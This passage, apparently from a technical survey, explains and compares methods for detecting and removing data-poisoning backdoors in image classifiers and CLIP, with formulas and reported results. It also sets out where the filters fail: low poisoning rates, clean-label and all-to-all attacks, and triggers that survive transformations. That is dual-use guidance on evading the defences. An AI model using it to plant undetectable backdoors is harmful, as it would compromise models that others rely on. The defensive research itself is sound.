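The theory behind the estimator assumes that the clean data follows a bell curve and that there are at least on the order of d²/ε² samples, where d is the number of dimensions. Hayase and colleagues' representations had 4,096 dimensions, so d² alone is about 17 million, but a CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000 images. Step 1 therefore reduces the number of dimensions.

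If k is too small, the filter may discard the direction that contains the poison. If it is too large, the filter keeps directions in which the clean data is far from a bell curve, and the estimate becomes inaccurate. Hayase and colleagues therefore try many values of k. For each one, they remove the suspicious samples, whiten the class again using the covariance of the rest, and compute the average score. They keep the k with the highest average. Across their attacks, a fixed k of 100 removed 86.8% of the poison on average but only 4% in the worst case. Choosing k adaptively removed 98.2% on average and 87.1% in the worst case. They also use the average score to find the target class, picking the class where it is highest.

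Spectral signatures scores samples along a single direction, which is a weakness if the poison is spread over several. SPECTRE uses a weighted sum over all k directions:

τ_i = h̃_iᵀ Q h̃_i / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I)/(‖Σ̃‖ − 1)).

Σ̃ is the covariance of the whole class after whitening, ‖Σ̃‖ is its largest variance in any direction, I is the identity matrix, and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. The score gives more weight to directions in which the whitened class still has large variance. At α = 0, it weights all directions equally, and as α grows, it approaches the squared projection onto the top direction. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4. In one attack that spread 250 poisoned images over more than one direction, scoring by the top direction alone left 97 of them in the data, while α = 4 left 30.

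Hayase and colleagues compared SPECTRE with spectral signatures by adding images of trucks with one altered pixel to the "deer" class of CIFAR-10. With 500 poisoned images, both filters removed the backdoor. With 125, attack success was 62.7% without a filter, 0% after SPECTRE and 83.4% after spectral signatures. They attribute the increase after spectral signatures to the removal of clean images. But this would raise the poisoned share of the class only from about 2.4% to 2.5%, so some of the increase may be variation between training runs.

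In the same test with 125 poisoned images, the filter removed none of them without whitening, 51 when it whitened with the ordinary covariance, and 124 when it used a robust estimate of the covariance instead.

SPECTRE has performed less well in other researchers' tests. Khaddaj and colleagues found that it had almost no effect on a simple dirty-label backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on small synthetic datasets condensed from larger ones. It worked in some cases on images of house numbers but could not separate the poison on CIFAR-10. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* provides some theoretical support by proving that a defence with SPECTRE as its filter prevents backdoors in a simplified setting.

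### Where latent separability fails

The variance formula predicts that spectral signatures will fail when the poisoned share is small, and experiments by Hayase and colleagues confirmed this. Their single-pixel trigger worked down to about 64 poisoned images but spectral signatures only down to about 256, so an attacker who stays between these numbers has a working backdoor that the filter misses. Tran and colleagues had removed most of the poison at 250 images, so the exact limits depend on the trigger and the classes. Faint triggers also reduce the distance Δ. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 as an example of poor separation between the two groups.

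In a clean-label attack, only the trigger can set a poisoned sample apart from the rest of its class. Hayase and colleagues tested three versions of one such attack. With 250 poisoned images, spectral signatures removed all of them in two versions and 47 in the third. With 125, it removed 1, 0 and 28. SPECTRE removed all the poisoned images in every run, so clean labels weaken the separation between poisoned and clean samples but don't always eliminate it.

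**Natural subgroups.** The variance formula applies to any two groups, including two kinds of clean image. If a class is half cats and half dogs, and their averages lie 3.5 standard deviations apart, the variance along the line between those averages is 1 + ½ × ½ × 3.5², or about 4, which is enough to hide the poison in the earlier example. K-means might also split the class into cats and dogs.

In experiments this problem was smaller than the formula suggests. Tran and colleagues merged CIFAR-10's cats and dogs into a class called "pets" and added poisoned cars. Their filter removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 and still sorted about 99.9% of the samples correctly. They suspect a network doesn't learn to place 7s and 9s far apart if it never has to distinguish them.

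But those subgroups were large. Neither experiment included a small one, such as a rare breed that makes up 5% of the dog photographs, whose geometry would be more like that of poison. Whitening might make such a group harder to tell from poison, because a robust estimator that excludes a small poisoned group may also exclude a small natural one.

**Many target classes.** In an all-to-all attack, the trigger shifts each class's label to the next, so a triggered horse is labelled a ship and a triggered ship a truck. The network therefore has to recognise the original class as well as the trigger. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested seven such attacks on CIFAR-10. Activation clustering caught at most 0.04% of the poisoned images in any of them and flagged about 10% of the clean images.

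**Deliberate overlap.** An attacker can also craft poisoned samples whose representations overlap with those of clean ones.

### Activation gradients

Later methods measure properties of the network's internal representations other than their position. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) uses Gram matrices, which multiply the activations of every pair of features to capture which features are active together. In Yuan, Wei and colleagues' *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023), this method, called Beatrix, found 87.2% of the samples poisoned with a patch trigger on CIFAR-10. Its average over twelve attacks was only 23.9%, with 8.6% of clean images flagged.

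Yuan and colleagues' own filter, AGPD, uses gradients. A poisoned network must give horses with red squares and real aeroplanes similar representations, because it has to label both "airplane". But the two kinds of image look very different to begin with, so Yuan and colleagues expect the network to move them towards those representations in different directions.

To measure this, AGPD computes how a slight increase in each individual activation in a layer would change the score for the sample's label. It averages these values over positions in the image to get one number per feature, and these numbers form a vector g(x). The filter then works in three stages.

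First, it takes one verified clean image x₀ from each class and, at every layer, measures the angle between g(x₀) and g(x) for every training sample x in that class.

Next, AGPD looks for classes whose angles are unusually spread out, because a target class contains two sets of directions, while the directions in a clean class are similar. It compares each class's spread with the median across classes, chooses the layer with the clearest outlier, and marks a class as a target if its spread exceeds the median by more than about 7.4 robust standard deviations. When every class is a target, none is an outlier, so Yuan and colleagues use a fixed limit for the spread instead.

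Finally, it scores the samples within each target class. Let x_far be the sample whose gradient points furthest from that of x₀. The closeness of x to the clean image is

s(x) = (1 − cos θ_far) / ((1 − cos θ_far) + (1 − cos θ₀)),

where θ_far and θ₀ are the angles from g(x) to g(x_far) and g(x₀). A sample that points the same way as the clean image scores 1, and one that points the same way as x_far scores 0. AGPD removes samples that score below 0.05, recomputes the scores, and repeats. It then goes back to the round at which the distribution of scores had stopped changing much.

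Yuan and colleagues tested AGPD against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and eight on Tiny ImageNet, poisoning 10% of the training set in dirty-label attacks and 5% in clean-label ones. On average, AGPD found 96.7% of the poisoned samples on CIFAR-10 with a false positive rate of 0.17%, and 99.9% on Tiny ImageNet with a false positive rate of 0.14%. It found at least 99.7% in both clean-label attacks. Against an attack designed to make activations overlap, it found 89.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 24.3% for spectral signatures.

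With only 0.5% of the training set poisoned, AGPD also found around 90% of the poisoned samples under most of the attacks in that test, while activation clustering found almost none. But 0.5% of CIFAR-10 is 250 images, or about 5% of the target class if they all go there. That is ten times the poisoned share at which the variance in the earlier example fell to 1.18.

AGPD needs a reference set, which held ten images per class in the main tests. With one image per class, the true positive rate stayed above 90% for many attacks.

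### FLARE: using every layer

Hou and colleagues wanted a filter that needs no clean images and works on all-to-all attacks. They found that the layer at which poisoned and clean samples separate depends on the attack. With a patch trigger in an all-to-all attack, the two groups were visibly separated in the shallow and middle layers but mixed in the deep ones, so a filter that uses only the last hidden layer would miss the poisoned samples.

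The FLARE filter therefore combines information from all the hidden layers. Each layer produces a set of feature maps, which are grids that record how strongly a feature is present at each position in the image. FLARE uses the averages and variances stored in the network's normalisation layers to convert each activation into a value that is low when the activation is unusually large or small for that feature. It then keeps the lowest value from each map and joins these values into one vector per image.

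FLARE then reduces the dimension of the vectors and splits the whole dataset, rather than each class, into two clusters. Its density-based method requires samples to lie closer and closer together to count as one group, so loose clusters break up sooner than tight ones. FLARE flags the cluster that stays intact over the wider range of densities, because samples with the same trigger should be packed more tightly than clean images of many kinds.

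Clean images can also form tight clusters, one for each class, especially in the deepest layers. So before the final split, FLARE drops layers from the end of the network one at a time until the larger cluster holds together well enough to pass a threshold. In one test, skipping this step raised the false positive rate from 0% to 20.15%.

Hou and colleagues tested FLARE against 22 attacks on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the training set poisoned. Seven attacks were all-to-all, and another seven gave poisoned images random labels so that the trigger would cause errors with no particular target class. FLARE found more than 95% of the poisoned images in every attack except a warping trigger with random labels, where it found 80.5%. Its false positive rate never exceeded 0.27%.

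Yuan and colleagues also tested seven of the attacks on CIFAR-10 at the same poisoning rate. Each pair of numbers gives the true positive rate and the false positive rate in per cent.

| Attack | AGPD | FLARE |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (a small patch) | 90.1 / 0.03 | 100 / 0.00 |
| Blended (a second image mixed into the photograph) | 99.98 / 0.02 | 100 / 0.02 |
| SSBA (a different pattern in each image) | 99.6 / 0.04 | 99.98 / 0.01 |
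| WaNet (a slight warping) | 97.8 / 0.31 | 98.1 / 0.00 |
| Input-Aware (a pattern that depends on the image) | 88.3 / 1.13 | 100 / 0.00 |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 97.3 / 0.02 | 100 / 0.00 |
| SSBA, all-to-all | 98.1 / 0.02 | 99.7 / 0.27 |

These numbers come from separate experiments by the filters' own designers, so small differences mean little. Even large differences can come from the set-up. Activation clustering found 99.5% of the BadNets poison in Hou and colleagues' experiment but none in Yuan and colleagues'. Yuan and colleagues suspect that their high poisoning rate caused the failure. They poisoned a tenth of CIFAR-10, or 5,000 images, so poison made up about half of the target class and there was no small cluster for the filter to find. The filter flagged no images, clean or poisoned, which fits this explanation.

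FLARE recovers most of what the older filters lose on all-to-all attacks, and it found all the poison in the one clean-label attack that Hou and colleagues tried. It is less convincing on datasets with no poison, where it flagged only 0.01% of CIFAR-10 but 2.89% of Tiny ImageNet, or about 2,900 good images.

FLARE's sensitivity to the threshold for dropping layers is another weakness. At the default of 0.02, FLARE flagged no clean images in the clean-label attack, but at 0.04 it flagged 33.9% of them. At 0.05, it flagged 40.7% of the clean images in an all-to-all attack. A defender would notice that a third of the data had disappeared but would have no poison labels to help choose a better threshold.

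Hou and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate but went no lower than 2% of the training set. On CIFAR-10 that is 1,000 images, eight times as many as Hayase and colleagues needed for a single-pixel backdoor that worked on 62.7% of triggered images.

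## Filtering by symmetry

A geometric filter compares each sample with the rest of its class, while a symmetry filter compares it with altered copies of itself. If the model's answer depends on a trigger, it may change when the trigger moves or disappears.

### The consistency score

Let G be the chosen set of transformations, and let f(x) be the label that the scoring model gives to image x. The consistency score is then

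c(x) = (number of g in G with f(g(x)) = f(x)) / (number of g in G).

G is a group in the mathematical sense if doing any two of its transformations in a row gives another one in the set, and if each can be undone. Mirroring qualifies because mirroring a picture twice restores it, but a shift that pushes pixels off the edge does not, because those pixels can't be recovered. The score works whether or not G is a group, as long as each transformation preserves the right answer.

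Suppose an image of a horse in the red-square dataset has a 3×3 square in its bottom right corner and the label "airplane". The defender makes eight copies of the image. Four are shifted horizontally or vertically by four pixels. The other four are mirrored, which moves the square to the bottom left, and then shifted diagonally.

| Copies | Square stays in the picture | Square is cut off |
|---|---|---|
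| Straight shifts | left, up | right, down |
| Diagonal shifts after mirroring | up and right | up and left, down and left, down and right |

Five of the eight copies show an ordinary horse without the square, and the model labels them "horse". The other three still contain the square. If the model responds to the square in its new position, it labels those three "airplane", and the score is 3/8. A clean horse image keeps its label in all eight copies and scores 1.

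Some real clean images score below 1. If a model changed its answer on 3% of shifted clean copies, independently, about 22% of clean images would have at least one changed answer among their eight copies. A filter that flagged every score below 1 would discard that 22%, while one that flagged only scores of 3/8 or less would discard almost no clean images. In practice the changes probably cluster on blurred or unusual images, so some clean images would score very low.

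The score is also weak against clean-label attacks. When a shift removes the trigger from a real aeroplane, the picture still shows an aeroplane, and the model will probably still label it "airplane". The poisoned sample then scores 1, like a clean one.

### Rotating the image: FCT

A representation can move a long way without the label changing, so measuring the movement can reveal more than counting labels. Chen, Wu and Wang, in *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples* (2022), score each training sample by

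Δ(x) = ‖e(x) − e(τ(x))‖²,

where e(x) is the representation of x and τ combines a rotation with an affine transformation, such as a shift, a change of scale or a slant. They call this metric feature consistency towards transformations (FCT), although a high value means low consistency.

Chen, Wu and Wang plotted a backdoored network's representations of CIFAR-10 images before and after transforming the images. Before the transformation, poisoned images of different objects formed one cluster. Afterwards they scattered towards the classes of the objects they showed, while clean images moved much less. The researchers suggest that the network overfits to the trigger because triggers vary far less than objects do, so a slight rotation is enough to stop the trigger from matching what the network learned.

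To use the metric, they train a network on the suspect data for a few epochs (passes through the data) and rank all samples by Δ. They treat the lowest 20% as clean and the highest 5% as poisoned, and leave the rest undecided. They report that in most cases, almost all samples in both groups were labeled correctly.

But their attacks poisoned 10% of the training set. On CIFAR-10 that is 5,000 images, and the top 5% of the ranking can contain at most half of them. Deleting that group and retraining would leave at least 2,500 poisoned images, which is more than enough to plant a backdoor. So instead of simply deleting samples, they use the two selected groups in one of two ways:

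- **D-BR** repairs the backdoored network. It alternates between training the network to unlearn the labels of the suspected poison and training it to relearn the labels of the presumed clean images.
- **D-ST** trains a new network. While the network learns its representations, D-ST uses only the labels of the presumed clean images. It then trains the final classifier on those images, with a small penalty for reproducing the labels of the suspected poison.

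Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, D-BR reduced average attack success from 97.3% to 0.3%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 92.4%. D-ST left average attack success at 1.2% and clean accuracy at 91.7%. D-BR left attack success at 0.24% or less on both of the clean-label attacks among the seven, which supports measuring representations instead of counting changed labels.

To test the metric separately from the training method, they replaced FCT in D-BR with other scores. D-BR failed on three of four attacks with spectral signatures, but kept attack success below 0.5% on all four with FCT. However, the high poisoning rate put spectral signatures at a disadvantage. When poison makes up about half of the target class, the class average lies about midway between the poisoned and clean samples. Both groups are then about equally far from the average, so a squared distance doesn't separate them.

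The fixed shares also do harm when there is no poison. On clean CIFAR-10, D-BR would train the network to unlearn the labels of 2,500 clean images.

### Denoising the image: UltraClean

Removing visual noise from a photograph should also leave the answer unchanged. Zhao and Lao (2023) use this to filter training data in *UltraClean*. They argue that a trigger adds pixels that don't match the rest of the image, and that the effect of this mismatch grows through the layers of a network.

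UltraClean first trains a network on the suspect data. It then makes two denoised copies of every training image. One replaces each pixel with a weighted average of pixels whose surroundings look similar, and the other replaces it with the median of its neighbours. If v, v₁ and v₂ are the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes for the original and the two copies, the score is

s(x) = ‖v − v₁‖₁ + ‖v − v₂‖₁,

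the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose the network gives a horse with a red square a 95% chance of being an aeroplane and a 5% chance of being a horse. If both copies reverse those numbers, each contributes 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, and the score is 3.6 out of a possible 4. A clean image whose probabilities shift by five points in both copies would score 0.2.

The defender removes a chosen share of the dataset, starting with the highest-scoring samples, and retrains. Against four dirty-label attacks on CIFAR-10, removing 30% of the data eliminated 97.8% of the poisoned samples on average and left attack success at 3.1% or less.

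Zhao and Lao also tested three clean-label attacks without telling the filter which class was the target. The label-consistent attack puts a patch on images altered to make them hard to classify. The sinusoidal attack adds faint stripes to road signs. The hidden-trigger attack adds a faint perturbation, and the trigger never appears in the training data.

| Attack and dataset | Data removed | Poison found | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
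|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent, CIFAR-10 | none | – | 99.98% | 87.73% |
| | 10% | 88.80% | 74.95% | 87.29% |
| | 30% | 97.40% | 1.59% | 85.00% |
| Sinusoidal, road signs | none | – | 51.53% | 95.49% |
| | 10% | 9.45% | 40.08% | 96.52% |
| | 30% | 39.86% | 1.91% | 88.54% |
| Hidden-trigger, ImageNet | none | – | 48.00% | 50.27% |
| | 1% | 57.25% | 9.20% | 50.06% |
| | 4% | 83.50% | 0.00% | 50.10% |

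The hidden-trigger result is the most impressive, because only 400 of more than a million images were poisoned and removing 1% of the data eliminated 229 of them. In separate tests on ten ImageNet classes with the target class known, UltraClean caught 72% to 100% of the poisoned images, while spectral signatures caught none in eight of the ten classes.

On the label-consistent attack, UltraClean caught nearly all of the 2,000 poisoned images by removing 30% of CIFAR-10, but this also discarded about 13,000 clean images, a false positive rate of 27%. Removing only 10% kept many more clean images but left 224 poisoned ones, and the backdoor still worked on three-quarters of triggered inputs.

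Against the sinusoidal attack, UltraClean caught 9.45% of the poison, no better than removing a tenth of the data at random, which would catch about 10%. This is probably because the stripes are smooth and wide, so the median of a few neighbouring pixels is close to the original value and the denoised copy keeps the stripes.

Attack success fell to 1.9% after UltraClean removed 30% of the road-sign images, even though 89 of the 148 poisoned images remained. Discussing another attack, Zhao and Lao suggest that some poisoned samples may matter more than others for planting a backdoor. Losing almost a third of the training data may also have weakened the backdoor. Without a comparison run that removes 30% at random, it's hard to tell how much of the drop depended on which images the filter removed.

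The accuracy lost when UltraClean removes 30% of a dataset depends on how much spare data the defender has. Zhao and Lao conclude that the filter is safe to use on any dataset, because removing that share of a clean one lowered accuracy by only 0.08 points. But it lowered accuracy by 2.7 points in the label-consistent test and by 7 points on the road signs.

### When poisoned samples are the stable ones

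Other filters rely on the opposite pattern and flag inputs whose labels are unusually stable. In *STRIP* (2019), Gao, Xu and colleagues blend an input with several other images, one at a time, and record the model's predictions. Blending a horse with a ship or a frog confuses the model, so the predictions vary. But if the horse has a strong trigger, the model may assign every blend to the target class. STRIP measures the variation by entropy,

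H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k,

where p_k is the probability of class k. With ten classes, H is 0 when the model is certain and about 3.3 when it considers all ten equally likely. STRIP averages the entropy over the blends and flags inputs with a low average.

*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) multiplies all the pixel values in an image by 2, 3 and so on, and counts how often the model keeps its original label. This is the consistency score again, but here a high score is suspicious. Pixel values stop at 255, so multiplying a photograph by 3 turns much of it white. A pure red square has red, green and blue values of 255, 0 and 0. Multiplying these by 3 and capping them at 255 leaves them unchanged, so the square stays red while the horse fades.

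*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies both as test-time defences, which screen inputs once a model is in use. It also lists *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which scales the model's parameters instead of the image. A defender who has the training data can run the same tests on it.

Zhao and Lao used STRIP to filter poisoned training images. It worked well on the label-consistent attack, where the poisoned images had entropies near zero and the clean ones were widely spread. It failed on the sinusoidal and hidden-trigger attacks, where the two groups overlapped. The failures are unsurprising because the hidden-trigger images don't contain the trigger, and STRIP's blending weakens the sinusoidal attack's already faint stripes.

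The direction of the test depends on what the transformation damages:

| | Natural content survives | Natural content is damaged |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger is damaged** | Clean samples are more stable, so flag changes (FCT, UltraClean) | Both kinds change, so the test can't separate them |
| **Trigger survives** | Both kinds are stable, so the test can't separate them | Poisoned samples are more stable, so flag stability (STRIP, SCALE-UP) |

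The same kind of transformation can belong in different cells depending on its strength and the trigger. A slight rotation might spoil a detailed trigger pattern but leave a plain square recognisable. A large rotation might also make the horse unrecognisable.

A defender who filters in the wrong direction can make the dataset worse. Suppose a dataset of 50,000 images contains 500 poisoned ones, and the trigger survives blending. If the defender blends the images and removes the 30% whose labels change most often, the filter might discard 15,000 clean images and no poisoned ones, which would raise the poisoning rate from 1% to 1.4%.

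Running one test of each kind would catch more triggers but also cause more false alarms. Similar tests for text perturb words instead of pixels.

### Triggers that survive every transformation

One limit that follows from the definition of the consistency score alone is that a trigger can have the same symmetry as the clean data.

If the trigger still works on a share p of the transformed copies, poisoned samples in a dirty-label attack have an average consistency score of about p, because the model usually assigns the other copies to their true class. If p is 3/8, poisoned samples score much lower than clean ones. If p is 97% and clean samples also keep their labels 97% of the time, the AUROC is about 50%, and no threshold can separate the groups.

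A uniform colour tint survives mirroring, shifts and rotations, so p is close to 1 for all three transformations. To detect the tint, the filter would need a transformation that changes colour, and the defender would have to suspect a tint to choose one.

Ordinary training can have the same effect on a patch. Many image models train with augmentation, which randomly flips or shifts each picture on every pass through the data. A network trained with flips learns the red square in both the right and the left corner. It will label the mirrored horse "airplane" just as confidently as the original, so a mirror test will miss the poisoned image.

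An experiment by Zhao and Lao fits this reasoning. They denoised a dataset with a patch trigger and trained a network on the result. Attack success was still about 90%, compared with 100% without denoising, so the network had learned the denoised version of the trigger. A filter that used this network and the same denoising would probably score the poisoned images as quite stable.

The defender can avoid this problem by training the scoring model without the transformations used in the test. But augmentation also teaches the model to recognise mirrored or shifted clean images. Without it, the model's predictions will change on more clean images, so the filter may miss fewer poisoned images but wrongly flag more clean ones. The final model can still use augmentation, because the scoring model is discarded after filtering.

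### Clean data that lacks the symmetry

The other limit is that clean data may lack the symmetry. A mirrored left-turn sign is a right-turn sign, a 6 turned upside down is a 9, a mirrored b is a d, and a mirrored chest scan shows the heart on the wrong side. When the model correctly changes its answer for a transformed image, the filter will count the change as evidence of poison.

The errors affect whole classes. Suppose a defender turns every image in a balanced set of handwritten digits upside down and flags those whose predicted label changes. With a perfect classifier, the filter would discard nearly all the 6s and 9s, which make up a fifth of the data. The overall false positive rate would be at least 20%, and the final model would have almost no examples of two of the ten digits.

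Sometimes the defender knows how the answer should change. Mirroring should turn "left" into "right" and leave "stop" as it is. The score can then count a copy as consistent when the model gives the expected new label:

c(x) = (number of g in G with f(g(x)) = ρ_g(f(x))) / (number of g in G),

where ρ_g is the rule that converts the old label into the new one. For an ordinary symmetry, ρ_g leaves every label alone. This version keeps the clean turn signs and can still flag a poisoned one, but it needs a correct rule for every class. For medical scans in which the side affects the diagnosis in a complicated way, it's safer to leave mirroring out.

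A model may also not have learned a symmetry that holds for the task. For example, a classifier trained only on side views of aeroplanes may mislabel a slightly tilted one that a person would still recognise. Clean samples from small or unusual groups are most likely to be mislabelled this way, so rare breeds remain a problem for symmetry filters, as they are for geometric filters.

### Exact symmetries of the data

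The transformations above rely on the correct label staying the same. An exact symmetry of the data distribution is a stronger condition. It requires a transformed sample to be just as likely to occur as the original:

P(g(x)) = P(x) for every sample x and every g in G.

None of the filters discussed here uses a known symmetry of this kind. FCT's rotated photographs and UltraClean's denoised ones are recognisable, but a camera would produce them less often than the originals.

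If such a symmetry did hold, a defender could look for poison without training a model. Suppose clean images are exactly as likely to occur as their mirror images, and 20 images in the dataset have a bright square on the right while none has one on the left. If each square were equally likely to be on either side, the probability that all 20 would be on the right is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. With 500 squares, it would be 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, which is negligible. But if the defender searched a million possible patterns, each appearing in 20 images, about one would be expected to appear only on the right by chance, so the defender would need more examples or fewer candidate patterns.

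Few collections of photographs meet the symmetry condition. Writing runs in one direction, and a photographer's watermark may always be in the same corner. The test would flag the watermark along with the trigger square, and it would miss a trigger that tints the whole image uniformly. Simulated data or overhead images with no preferred direction might suit the test better, if the defender can verify how they were produced.

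### Telling injected triggers from natural ones

Researchers also use symmetry to examine or repair models without scoring individual training samples. Scanners that search a model for backdoor triggers also find natural triggers in clean models. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) offers a test for distinguishing injected triggers from natural ones.

The test begins after a scanner has found a pattern that makes the model assign images of a victim class V to a target class T. It assumes that a natural trigger works by adding the features that normally distinguish T from V, while an injected trigger works through features that have little to do with that difference. For example, a natural trigger that makes the model classify one kind of bird as another might contain the second bird's beak.

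EX-RAY compares features inside the network. Let a(x) be the activations at one layer, and let h be the rest of the network. EX-RAY looks for a mask M, with one number between 0 and 1 for each feature, that meets two conditions for images x_V and x_T of the two classes:

h(M·a(x_T) + (1 − M)·a(x_V)) = T
h(M·a(x_V) + (1 − M)·a(x_T)) = V

The method searches for the smallest feature mask that meets a symmetry requirement over a set of image pairs. Copying the masked features from a T image into a V image must change the answer to T, and copying them the other way must change it to V.

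It computes one mask, M₁, for the difference between clean V and clean T images. A separate mask, M₂, describes the difference between V images with and without the trigger. EX-RAY judges the trigger natural if the masks overlap enough:

Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β · min(ΣM₁, ΣM₂).

Suppose the masks select 10 and 8 features, and the threshold β is one half. If the masks share 7 features, the overlap is 7/8 of the smaller mask, so EX-RAY calls the trigger natural. If they share only 1, it calls the trigger injected. Because the search for masks is imperfect, EX-RAY also calls a trigger natural if each mask works in place of the other at least 80% of the time.

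Checking one direction is not enough, because a patch can change an answer by hiding features of V instead of adding features of T. In one clean model, the one-way masks for the classes and for a natural trigger shared only one feature, while the symmetric masks overlapped heavily. But on six sets of models from the TrojAI competition, the two-way test was only 0.4 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the better one-way test.

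The larger gain came from adding EX-RAY to an existing scanner called ABS. In one set, 276 models had a planted polygon trigger and 552 were clean. ABS alone flagged 254 of the backdoored models and 218 of the clean ones. With EX-RAY, it flagged 198 backdoored models and 19 clean ones. The combination removed 91% of the false alarms but missed 56 more backdoors, and overall accuracy rose from 71.0% to 88.3%. Liu, Shen and colleagues also reported in *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (2022) that accuracy for attacks with large or complex triggers was 80% to 88%, compared with 50% to 70% for three other scanners.

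EX-RAY needs a few verified clean images of each class, and it can mistake a natural trigger for an injected one or the reverse. In one clean model, two road signs were so similar that almost any small change made the model confuse them. The trigger that ABS found there didn't resemble the real difference between the signs, so EX-RAY wrongly classified it as injected. In another model, the two classes differed mainly in whether the border was red or white, and the attacker's trigger was a red polygon, so EX-RAY wrongly classified it as natural.

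The test also can't show who put a pattern in the data. If the verified cat pictures contain no hats, hats in an honest collector's cat pictures may look like an injected trigger.

The distinction can still help with repair. Liu and colleagues trained five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models to ignore the triggers a scanner had found in them, then searched for new ones. The smallest working trigger grew from 19 to 97 pixels on average in the backdoored models, but only from about 26 to 60 in the clean ones. Natural triggers were harder to remove, probably because they come from real similarities between classes.

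### Interchangeable neurons

Neural networks have a symmetry of their own. The neurons within a hidden layer have no fixed order, so swapping two of them, along with all their connections, leaves every output unchanged. If W_l holds the weights of layer l, and P_l is a matrix that reorders that layer's neurons, the reordered network has weights

W_l′ = P_l W_l P_{l−1}ᵀ,

with no reordering of the inputs or the final outputs. Peng and colleagues use this exact symmetry in Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC), a method for repairing a backdoored model.

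A tiny network shows why reordering is useful. Let

f(x) = 2·max(0, x) + 3·max(0, −x).

The network has two hidden neurons with input weights 1 and −1 and output weights 2 and 3. Swapping the neurons gives input weights −1 and 1 and output weights 3 and 2, but doesn't change the function the network computes. Averaging the original and swapped weights, however, gives input weights of 0 and 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every x.

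In a backdoored network, this midpoint loses both the ordinary task and the backdoor. Training on clean images can restore the ordinary task, but those images give the network no reason to relearn the trigger. TSC does this along a curve between the original weights θ_A and the reordered weights θ_B:

γ(t) = (1 − t)²θ_A + 2t(1 − t)θ_C + t²θ_B.

At t = 0 the curve gives the original network, and at t = 1 the reordered one. The defender trains only θ_C, using clean data, so that networks all along the curve perform well on clean images. Each round of TSC then has two stages:

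1. Reorder a copy of the model so that its neurons match the original as badly as possible, train the curve between them, and take the network at t = 0.4. This raises the loss on poisoned samples, meaning that the network fits the attacker's labels less well, but it also lowers clean accuracy.
2. Reorder that network so that its neurons match the original as well as possible, train another curve between the two, and again take the network at t = 0.4. This recovers much of the clean accuracy while keeping the loss on poisoned samples high.

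One round was not enough to remove the backdoor, so Peng and colleagues use three, with a little further training in between.

The TSC paper proves that a worse match between neurons gives a higher upper bound on the average loss along the curve. A higher bound allows a higher loss but doesn't guarantee one, so the evidence that TSC removes backdoors comes from the experiments.

In those experiments, TSC used a reference set of 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. Attack success fell below 15% in every supervised test. The hardest case on CIFAR-10 was a blended trigger at a 1% poisoning rate, where attack success fell from 94.9% to 12.5%. An older method, mode connectivity repair, also trains a curve on clean data but doesn't reorder the neurons. Against a trigger that varied from image to image, it left attack success at 92.1%, compared with 2.2% for TSC. This suggests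 that the reordering accounts for much of the effect.

Clean accuracy fell by up to 4.9 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 9 points on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. A filter that finds most of the poison with few false positives would reduce accuracy less.

TSC has the advantage of not requiring class labels. Peng and colleagues also applied it to CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions. CLIP's training data is not public, so they used about 120,000 captioned images from a public collection as the reference set. In a test on everyday objects, attack success fell from 99.9% to 0.9% and accuracy fell from 94.1% to 90.3%. On photographs of food, attack success fell from nearly 100% to 0.3%, but accuracy fell by six percentage points.

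## Filtering by how the model responds to training data

Geometric and symmetry filters use a trained model's responses to its inputs. Other filters use the model's response to its training data, measuring which samples help it learn which others or how easily it learns each one.

In the red-square dataset, training on some of the poisoned images strengthens the model's response to the others. Khaddaj and colleagues built a filter that searches for groups of training samples that affect each other in this way.

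### The strength of a feature

Khaddaj and colleagues treat a feature as a yes-or-no question about an image, such as whether it contains cat ears or a red square. The feature's support is the set of training samples for which the answer is yes. For the red square, the support is the 500 poisoned images.

A sample's margin measures how well a model has learned it. The margin is the model's score for the sample's label minus its highest score for any other label. For example, a poisoned image of a horse labeled "airplane" has a positive margin when the model classifies it as an airplane.

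Let g(k) be the average margin on samples with the feature when the training set contains exactly k such samples. The average covers many random training sets but leaves out any set that contains the sample itself, so the model can't succeed by memorising it. The feature's strength is the gain from one more sample:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

If the average margin on red-square images is 2.00 with 100 of them in the training set and 2.03 with 101, the strength at k = 100 is 0.03. Adding one more image with some sky would change the margin on other sky images much less.

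Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is at least some amount δ stronger than any other feature with the same number of samples in its support. If p samples are poisoned, the assumption applies at k = p/2, because each training set is a random half of the data and typically contains p/2 poisoned samples.

They justify this by pointing out that a working backdoor needs a low g(0) and a high g(p), so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. But the assumption requires a steep rise at p/2 in particular, which doesn't follow.

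### Datamodels

A defender doesn't know which feature is the trigger, so they can't compute g for it directly. Khaddaj and colleagues get around this with datamodels. A datamodel is a linear formula that predicts the margin on one sample z from the list of samples in the training set:

predicted margin on z = sum of w(z, i) over all samples i in the training set.

The weight w(z, i) estimates how much training on sample i raises the margin on z. To fit the weights, the group trained 100,000 models on random halves of the dataset and recorded the margins. Their second assumption is that the margins predicted from these weights have an average squared error of at most r. A defender can check this one by training more models.

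The defender can use the weights to estimate the strength of any group of samples without knowing what its members have in common. For each member, the defender takes the average weight from samples inside the group and subtracts the average weight from samples outside it. The estimate is the average of these differences over all members.

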